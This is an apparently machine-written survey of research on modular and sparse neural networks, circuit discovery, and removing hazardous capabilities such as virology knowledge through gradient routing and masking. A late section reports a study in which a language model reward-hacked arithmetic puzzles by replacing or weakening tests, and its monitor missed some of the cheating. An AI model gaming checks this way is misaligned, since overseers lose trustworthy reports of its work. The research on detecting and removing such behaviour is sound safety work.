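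The two goals share their subtasks, so a modular network can switch between them with few changes. Let l be 1 if there is an object on the left and 0 otherwise, and let r be the equivalent for the right. The network can compute "and" by checking whether l + r is above 1.5, and "or" by checking whether it is above 0.5. A network with a separate detector for each side only has to change this threshold, while one without separate detectors may have to change many weights. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

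Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used the same retina but kept the goal fixed and added a penalty equal to the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections. Selection always favoured accuracy, and took the penalty into account a quarter of the time. They ran evolution 50 times with the penalty and 50 times without it, for 25,000 generations each. They then took networks that had reached perfect accuracy, including some from extra runs, and measured how quickly they adapted to the other goal.

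| Median result, unless stated otherwise | With connection cost | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Newman's Q | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 56% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 98% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 3 | 65 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 12 | 222.5 |

Clune and colleagues also searched for accurate networks with every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect ones throughout the range, which helps explain why selection for accuracy alone did not produce modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular, because a modular network can need fewer connections. For example, the earlier network that outputs a + b and c − d needs six connections if each neuron serves one output, but 12 if both neurons serve both.

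Selection for low connection cost was important. When the researchers instead made mutations that delete connections ten times as common as those that add them, the networks became neither sparser nor more modular. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also produces a hierarchy of modules. Without the cost, no such hierarchy formed, even when the task was hierarchical.

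A connection cost can also make networks more modular when the task has no modules. Clune and colleagues tried a task that requires information from the whole retina, in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. Modularity still rose, although it stayed lower than on the original task. A cluster that forms under this pressure may therefore not correspond to any subtask that a person would recognise.

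### A replication that failed

In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's experiment with neural networks. Its networks did not become modular whether the goal was fixed or kept switching, and changing the mutation rate, population size or selection method made no difference. The team had not attempted a separate experiment with logic circuits. It had also simplified how the program chose parents, but argued that an effect general enough to explain modularity in nature should not depend on such details.

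Many tangled networks can solve the task, and the team suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals selects for the few that happen to need only a tiny change to go from "and" to "or". Modular networks would then have an advantage only when a change is new, as in the test by Clune and colleagues, where each network faced one switch. To test this idea, the team proposed combining the same subtasks into a new goal at every switch. It also acknowledged that its program might simply be unable to find modular solutions.

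The replication seems more likely to be at fault than the original result, because Clune and colleagues also found that switching goals could make networks modular without a connection cost. At the best switching rate, these networks became about as modular as those evolved with a cost under a fixed goal. They were less modular when the goal changed slowly, so the effect is real but depends on the setup. The gene network simulation in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* also suggests that the setup matters, because alternating targets did not make those networks modular at any setting, even when only half of the target changed.

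The team planned a more exact replication. Its other posts, which CallumMcDougall (2022) collected in *Selection Theorems*, discuss how to define modularity and propose ten experiments for others to run.

All these experiments used simulated evolution, and the retina networks had at most 23 neurons, including the inputs, so it is hard to know how much the results carry over to gradient descent in a large model. Connection costs are easier to transfer than varying goals, since developers can add a penalty for connections to any loss function. Developers would have to know what the subtasks of predicting text are before they could vary the goals while keeping the subtasks the same.

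### Penalties on connections between clusters

Filan and colleagues, who used the normalized cut (n-cut) to measure clustering in ordinary networks, also tried to train networks to have a lower n-cut. Gradient descent cannot reduce the n-cut directly because the score depends on how the network is divided into separate groups, and that division cannot change in small steps. They instead added the k smallest eigenvalues of the normalized graph Laplacian to the loss. These eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, and their sum is never more than the lowest n-cut for k groups. The researchers also tried starting from random weights that already formed clusters. In simple layered networks, these methods increased clustering with little loss of accuracy.

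Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, used a cost closer to the biological one. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position in space. In its simplest form, the penalty is

λ Σ d_ij |w_ij|

where w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary L1 penalty treats all weights alike, whereas this one makes long connections more expensive than short ones.

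The penalty works poorly if a neuron starts far from the neurons it needs, so the method also swaps neurons. Suppose two chains each have an input, a hidden neuron and an output. The layers are one unit apart, as are the chains, and every connection has strength 1. If the two hidden neurons are in each other's places, all four connections run diagonally and the penalty is 5.7λ. Swapping the neurons along with their weights straightens the connections and lowers the penalty to 4λ, without changing what the network computes. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* notes that searching for good swaps takes a lot of computation, so the method does it only every so many training steps. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the method on small tasks, such as computing a formula, where diagrams of the trained networks showed how the formula was built up.

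In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues use a penalty that needs neither eigenvalues nor positions. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into clusters and measure the share of the squared weights that stay inside:

C = (sum of W_ij² within clusters) / (sum of all W_ij²)

Training minimizes the usual loss minus λC. Before training, the researchers arbitrarily assigned neurons to four equal clusters, because starting from clusters found by an algorithm gave no lasting benefit. When they divided an ordinary image classifier into two clusters, the best division they found had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

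Rescaling a neuron's weights in a ReLU network can improve both C and the n-cut without changing the network's output. This matters less if training removes the connections between clusters entirely, as it did in a small transformer that learned modular addition.

An earlier version of the paper, titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, stated in its abstract that the method helped models learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". The latest version still reports smaller circuits but concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

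In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with the penalty, one cluster looks like a functional module because it was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. However, clusters in a network trained without the penalty also specialized in particular classes. In a Gemma language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters did not specialize in types of question with or without the penalty, and the penalty made the model less accurate. These results fit Béna and Goodman's finding that clusters specialize strongly only when they are almost completely separate.

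There is better evidence that training for modularity produces smaller circuits. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the circuit for a class had on average 61% more weights in an ordinary network than in a clustered one. The penalty applied to only 1,024 of 271,424 weights, so removing those connections cannot account for the difference. Training with the penalty must also have reorganised the rest of the network. But the researchers measured this only in small image classifiers, and a smaller circuit is not necessarily understandable.

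### Transformers with almost no connections

The most extensive attempt to train an understandable language model used very few connections instead of clusters. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To enforce this limit, the training procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix after every step and sets the rest to zero. It allows all weights at first, then steadily reduces the number over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. The limit also covers the tables that convert tokens to numbers, and a milder rule lets only a quarter of the activations at each point be nonzero. A table that predicts the next token from the current one alone stays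 dense, so that the rest of the model doesn't have to use its few connections on common pairs of tokens.

The limit on nonzero weights discourages spreading a concept over many neurons because that uses more connections, just as mixing a + b and c − d takes twice as many connections as keeping them apart. The limit also let Gao and colleagues widen a model without changing its number of nonzero weights, which gave each neuron fewer connections. Wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. With the width fixed, removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse.

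To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. A node can be a neuron, one number inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. For each task, the researchers trained an on/off switch for every node to minimize a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes that are on. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over ordinary training text. They then looked for the smallest circuit, measured by the number of edges (nonzero weights between its nodes), with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

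When a sparse model and a dense model had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Counting edges favors sparse models, because a typical node in a dense model connects to every node in the next layer. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small sparse models on simple stories and compared them with a dense model by node count. The sparse models needed fewer nodes on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models needed fewer nodes, and by a smaller margin.

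### Closing a quotation and counting brackets

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The clearest one closes a string of text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
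2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

A programmer might also separate finding the mark from identifying its kind. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses only nine of them, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Another circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, would be much harder to find this way. Its components have 100 connections, and the researchers explained it only in part.

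Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistakenly close a long nested list with one bracket. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model mistakenly use two. Both predictions held for the complete model, and making the list longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

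These predictions are the paper's best evidence that people can understand such a circuit. Researchers who had only searched for nodes that perform well on the task would have had no reason to expect either mistake.

### Small circuits that mislead

The 16-fold difference in size depends on the circuit search, and Drori found that this kind of search can produce circuits the model does not use. In one test, Drori replaced the task of predicting "she" or "he" after a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods" with a nonsensical one. The circuit had to predict "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the original task. The model had never learned the nonsensical rule, so the search must have built the circuit from parts that do other things.

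Drori also examined sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The search used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The complete model was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 found a circuit that did well on the original sentences. Many of these circuits almost always failed when the genders matched, which means they used the second name.

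Individual nodes could also change their meaning. One node in a circuit for recognising questions detected questions only after the rest of the model had been switched off. In another circuit, an attention head attended equally to all words, but in the complete model it attended mainly to the name.

Drori set missing nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". A commenter who had seen similar problems in parameter decomposition recommended searching for the most damaging combination of missing nodes, as is done there.

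Drori points out that these results count against the method used to search for circuits rather than against sparse training. They make the 16-fold figure less certain, because nobody knows whether the difference would be as large with a stricter search. They cast much less doubt on the bracket circuit, because it predicted errors in the complete model.

### Descriptions of single weights

A circuit explains what a node does in one task, but the node may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters in any text, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They remove the weight, collect the places where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a rule that picks out such places, for example "after an opening quotation mark".

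The rule has to pass two tests. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. In the first test, the researchers keep the weight only where the rule applies. If the loss rises by 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the weight's effect. In the second test, they remove the weight only where the rule applies. If the loss rises by 0.009, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. The rule's score is the lower of the two percentages. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens excludes rules such as "always", which would get a perfect result on the first test without explaining anything.

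The rules, which describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes, were tested on text that wasn't used to write them. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 9.6% in a sparse model of simple stories, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. Sparse training thus seems to make single weights more meaningful, although part of the gap may arise because a dense model divides its work among so many weights that removing one has hardly any effect to describe. Even in the best model, most of the sampled nonzero weights did not pass.

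### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of the extra computation comes from inefficient training, which leaves many neurons unused. The rest is harder to avoid, because AI chips are fast at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the units built for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the chip's other units perform about 60 trillion.

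The researchers conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's 2025 post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons and attention channels.

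OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests either making such training more efficient or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. For the second option, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training bridged models only on text that involves something important, such as deception, which would take less computation than imitating everything a large model does.

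Starting from the dense model's own weights takes even less compute, because there is no need to train a replacement model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites these weights as products of sparse matrices. The simplest option is to prune a trained model by deleting its least important weights, but Zhang (2026) found in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that this did not simplify the decisions of an image transformer.

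Zhang measured modularity by how far a network's n-cut was below that of shuffled copies. Pruning 70% of the weights raised this gap from 0.27 to 0.54, and pruning 90% raised it to 1.03. For each of 100 classes, Zhang then looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced the model's decisions, and required the circuits of every model to be equally faithful. The circuits contained an average of 15.0% of the nodes in the original model, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models. The pruned models' circuits had a third to a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights from the whole network.

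Zhang guarded against the problems that Drori found. The circuits had to match the model's own decisions rather than the correct labels, and a limit stopped the network from amplifying the few signals that remained. Restoring the pruned weights inside a class's original circuit repaired most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere. The circuits therefore seem to capture what the model's decisions depend on.

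The contrast with Gao and colleagues' models may come partly from the difference between images and code, or from counting nodes instead of edges. It probably also matters when the model is made sparse, because a model that becomes sparse during training can learn computations that suit its few connections, while pruning removes weights from a model that was trained without that limit.

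## Confining a capability to a part that can be removed

Training a model with very few connections makes some of its parts readable, but it takes a lot of computation. A more modest aim is to confine a capability to a known part of the model, even if nobody understands how that part works. For example, if all of a model's knowledge of virology sat in one set of weights, its developer could delete those weights before releasing the model without knowing how they stored it.

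In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to train a network so that a capability is confined to a removable part. They argue that controlling the mechanisms behind a few critical properties, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity for deception, might be enough to make an AI system safer, even if nobody understands the system completely.

Deleting a part successfully removes a capability only if the rest of the model still functions and cannot do the deleted part's job. The second condition is harder to check. A model can keep an ability after losing the part that normally provides it, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The remaining model may also relearn the ability with a little extra training.

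### Why ordinary experts are poor modules

A mixture-of-experts model contains small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. Anyone with the weights can delete an expert, so the model seems to have removable parts already. If some experts handled biology and others handled law, it would be easy to remove a subject by deleting its experts.

Experts in standard models mostly don't divide the work this way. *RouterInterp* (2026) compared the text each expert receives with the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. For most pairs of expert and source, the source made up no more of the expert's tokens than of the whole collection, although a few experts received a much larger share from one source. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped the tokens in a standard model by the experts they used. The groups had descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper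 names" and "definite articles", so the tokens of a single document were scattered over many groups.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) is more favourable, describing experts as carrying out precise tasks, often within one domain, such as handling legal and patent citations. But deleting an expert that narrow would leave most of the model's knowledge of the subject intact, so it is a poor module for a whole subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that neurons specific to one domain sit inside experts that serve several. Deleting such an expert would damage the other domains too.

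For each subject in a set of exams, Wang and colleagues kept the 25% of experts most relevant to it and discarded the rest. The standard model's score fell by more than 10 percentage points, and by about 15 when they kept only 12.5% of the experts. With all its experts, the model scored 42.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, so losing 10 points there would erase more than half of its advantage over guessing.

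### One pool of experts for each document

EMO is a mixture of experts that Wang and colleagues trained to have usable groups of experts. It relies on the fact that the tokens in a document usually share a subject. Let p_t(i) be the probability that the router assigns to expert i for token t. During training, EMO averages these probabilities over the document, and the d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool, D. It then rescales the probabilities so that only experts in the pool can be chosen:

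p̂_t(i) = p_t(i) / (sum of p_t(j) over all j in D) if i is in D, and 0 otherwise

Each token uses the few experts with the highest p̂_t(i). The layer sums their outputs, weighted by these probabilities, and adds the output of one shared expert that is always active.

Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one of them, and the pool size is two. A document of three tokens might have these probabilities:

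| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second token | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third token | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. The third token would have gone to expert 4, but now goes to expert 2 with probability 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. Over many documents, experts that often share a pool come to serve the same subjects. Nobody has to label the subjects, because EMO needs only the document boundaries.

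A model trained with one pool size worked badly with any other, so the researchers drew a new size at random for each document. They also changed how they calculated the training penalty for using experts unevenly. When calculated over only a few documents, the penalty pushed each document's tokens towards many different experts, which is the opposite of what the pool is for. Calculating it over many documents at once largely removed this conflict.

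EMO has 14 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active for any token, and 128 experts in each layer. Keeping only 25% of the experts lowered its performance by about 1 percentage point, and keeping only 12.5% lowered it by about 3. Five example questions were enough to choose the experts for a subject. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts EMO used for them, the groups matched subjects such as health and US politics.

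Wang and colleagues describe the full model as matching a standard one trained on the same trillion tokens, but it scored slightly lower on four of five sets of tests:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

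This is a small drawback for such a large gain in modularity. The researchers suggest that developers could also use EMO for safety, such as by switching off biomedical experts for some users. Their experiments provide little evidence for that use. Even if a quarter of the experts can do mathematics nearly as well as the whole model, the other three quarters might be able to do it too. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill has to show that the remaining experts, including the shared expert that every subject uses, cannot perform it.

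### Choosing where a network learns

EMO's groups form wherever training happens to put them. Gradient routing lets the developer choose the place in advance. Ordinarily, each training example adjusts every weight that influenced the output. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example. In its simplest form, the update is

new weight = old weight − η × m × g

where g is the gradient, η is the size of the training step, and m is 1 if this example may change this weight and 0 if it may not. The network still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

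Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and penalized the size of the 32 numbers. A decoder that received only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

Gradient routing can remove a capability from a language model by adding extra neurons, routing the training updates from unwanted text to them, and then deleting them. A short period of training on ordinary text repairs the damage from the deletion. One experiment tested this on a small model, with the goal of making it forget children's stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of the capability than data filtering, which leaves labelled text out of training.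 However, it also made the model worse at other stories.

The method can cope with text that nobody labelled, which Cloud and colleagues explain by absorption. Suppose a correct prediction needs a signal of 1, and the removable neurons have already learned from labelled stories to supply 0.9. An unlabelled story then produces an error of only 0.1 instead of 1, which leaves little error to train the other weights. The same effect appeared when the researchers routed a single token, "California", to one position in a model's residual stream, and that position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

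A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, separated the capability less cleanly. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small group of neurons. Deleting the group raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion at first harmed general ability more than its target. After a brief repair on web text and retraining on two virology examples, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text. Some of the removal therefore survived, but the effect was far smaller than the initial 1.69.

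### Selective gradient masking

In that method, the masks acted on gradients passing backwards through certain activations. This disturbed the training of other weights and still let some unwanted information into them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead masked the gradients of the weights themselves, in every layer. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The rules depend on how the text is labelled:

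| Text | General weights | Removable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Used but not updated | Used and updated |
| Unlabelled | Used and updated | Used and updated |
| Labelled as general | Used and updated | Switched off |

The last rule teaches the general weights to work on their own. After training, the researchers set the removable weights to zero.

The method should have an advantage over filtering when some of the text is unlabelled. The researchers tested this with a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They tried to remove Spanish but left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model handled Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The share that leaked into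 the general weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the removable weights, as expected from absorption.

On Wikipedia, selective masking reduced general knowledge by as much as losing about 5% of the training computation would (6% in the main text). The equivalent loss in medicine, chemistry and environmental science was larger, at 38%. In these subjects, the loss was 7% with a filter that removed only biology articles and 67% with a stricter filter that also removed articles on neighbouring subjects. Selective masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology.

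The researchers then retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they were as good at biology as a model that had never lost the ability. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps, the other filtered model took 325, and a model treated with RMU took only 50. RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted text, and the model's quick recovery suggests that most of the knowledge was still there.

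The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the amount in the original training data, which is strong resistance to relearning for a model this small. However, the masked model's loss on biology initially fell faster than an equally capable filtered model's, so some of the knowledge was easier to recover than one would expect from the total.

### Serving two kinds of user

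Filtering leaves a developer with one restricted model, while removable weights could let the developer give vetted researchers a complete version and everyone else a restricted one. Strict masking makes the complete version weak in the removable subject, because a small number of weights have to learn it almost alone. Before the removal, Shilov and colleagues' main model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. Looser masks raised this to 70%, but the removal was somewhat less thorough.

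Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train a large core together with several small modules. If h is the input to a layer, its output is

E_core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where each E is a small feed-forward network and each m is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 otherwise. Text about a restricted subject always updates its own module but updates the core only some of the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module, so the core learns to work with or without it.

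With this method, a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp came close to the results of five separately filtered models, and it took a fifth of the training computation. The four modules allow 16 combinations, and switching on several at once did not make any of them worse. The method's results were also close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

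A simpler approach did about as well when every document had a label. It trains a core on filtered text, then adds a small set of trained weights (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. It worked less well when several adapters were used at once and when labels were missing. When half the training data had no labels, this approach and filtering alone both left the model as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model after 85% of its training. The modular model was only as good as an ordinary model after 60%. That is still substantial, though much of it probably reflects general language skill, which helps to predict text on any subject.

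### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All these methods require training from scratch, so they cannot help with a model that already exists. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move hazardous knowledge into new experts in a finished mixture of experts:

1. In each layer, they copy the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with general text, and weaken the originals.
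2. They continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
3. They delete the new experts.
4. They use RMU to clean up what is left.

They measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. The results for biology, in per cent, were:

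| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Cleanup of the original model only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Cleanup only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and cleanup, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the new experts in place, then deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

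Deleting the experts left most of the knowledge in the three models. Before the cleanup, the models kept 65% to 84% of their original advantage over guessing in biology and 56% to 90% in cybersecurity. The abstract attributes a 48.4-point drop on Qwen3.5 to deletion, but that figure compares two versions whose other weights had already been cleaned. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned model raised its score to 80.8%, so they did contain the knowledge, but much of it had evidently been in the other weights too.

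The fine-tuning results are better evidence for the method. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, with life-science material left out, restored nearly everything that RMU alone had suppressed. The developer gets the best result by fine-tuning the complete model and deleting the experts just before release, because hazardous updates then tend to go into the experts that will be deleted. But someone who fine-tunes the public version doesn't have those experts. The closest test of that case is fine-tuning after deletion and cleanup, which undid 60% of the removal on Qwen3.5 without a deliberate attempt to recover hazardous knowledge.

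### Rebuilding a capability from general skills

Even after a perfect removal, a model might be able to work out the missing knowledge from what remains. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons is general biology. Removing enough to be safe may therefore make the model worse at legitimate work. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate two capabilities that overlap heavily.

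The experiments show some of this overlap. After deletion and cleanup, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on biology and health exam subjects, compared with 85.8% after cleanup alone, while its scores on other subjects differed by only one point. Shilov and colleagues expect that their method, like filtering, is vulnerable to users putting the missing information into the prompt.

It isn't clear whether the problem grows with scale. A more capable model should be better at filling gaps by reasoning, but Roland and colleagues found that larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on removed subjects. This may be because a growing share of what an ordinary model learns about a subject is specific to that subject. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, and they measured how well models predicted text, which is only indirect evidence about whether someone could use them to cause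 harm. When they tested whether retraining could restore a removed subject, they used only about half a million tokens per subject. They did not study how later training, such as rewarding good answers, affects the separation.

### Deciding what to isolate

Someone has to name the dangerous subject before any of these methods can isolate it. Selective masking and modular pretraining require this before the most expensive stage of training. A developer who discovers a new danger afterwards would have to train again or use the less thorough option of trying to move the knowledge. EMO needs no list of subjects, but its groups follow the topics of documents, and a dangerous skill may not match any of those topics.

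Absorption reduces the labelling required, since labelling some examples can capture others like them, but someone must still know which examples to start with. Virology and cybersecurity are plausible candidates because people already agree that they contain hazardous knowledge and can recognise much of the relevant text.

### Behaviour without its own data

Deception and other dangerous tendencies are harder to isolate than knowledge of a subject, because they can appear in any kind of text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. A language model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing a solution and copying out a test that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting a rule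 from the test, or changing the puzzle. An automatic monitor detected only the first kind.

When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing tests but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. The monitor missed these deletions, so anyone relying on it would have thought the problem was solved. The researchers then added two sets of new weights to the model, one of them removable. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the removable set, and all others updated both. The researchers left the reward unchanged, so the model had no incentive to hide its cheating. They also trained the model on separate programming problems with the removable set switched off. The complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts, but cheating of every kind fell almost to zero after the researchers deleted the removable set. On a version of the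 puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model without that set solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training.

In a control where every attempt updated both sets, deleting one still left cheating in about 22% of attempts, which shows that the routing mattered. The success seems to have depended partly on the monitor catching an easy way to cheat, because a model that already earns full reward by replacing the test has little to gain from other tricks. Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence of absorption, and updates did not separate between the two sets as clearly as they had in selective masking. They also report that the method fails if the complete model cheats every time, since it then produces no honest solutions to learn from, or if what the removable weights learn does not extend to cheating the monitor misses.

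Gradient routing therefore needs a monitor that recognises some instances of a bad behaviour, but not a separate body of data for it. If the model has a hidden aim, there may be no instances that a monitor can recognise. On CoinRun's original training levels, "move right" and "collect the coin" led to the same behaviour, so no label could have distinguished the two aims and routed them to different weights.

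## The argument from understandable parts to safer AI

On the original CoinRun levels, only looking inside the agent could have shown whether it was seeking the coin or just moving right. Many interpretability researchers hope to do the same for far more capable systems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like a medical scan, with a high chance of revealing problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would then try to correct the problems and scan the model again.

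This hope depends on five premises:

1. The behaviour that matters for safety comes from parts that are simpler than the whole network.
2. Researchers have methods that can find those parts.
3. People, or AI systems that assist them, can say what each part does.
4. Knowledge of the parts adds up to predictions about the whole system on new inputs.
5. Those predictions let developers detect or correct dangerous aims.

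Critics have challenged every premise of this argument. Some uses of interpretability need only two or three of the premises, so the research can still be useful if a premise is false in general.

### Whether dangerous behaviour has parts of its own

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, was unusually optimistic about the first premise. According to Evan Hubinger in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), Olah imagined translating a network into code that people could read. The code might be as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the network.

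Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think this expects too much of a complex system. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model. They argue that compressing a model loses the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

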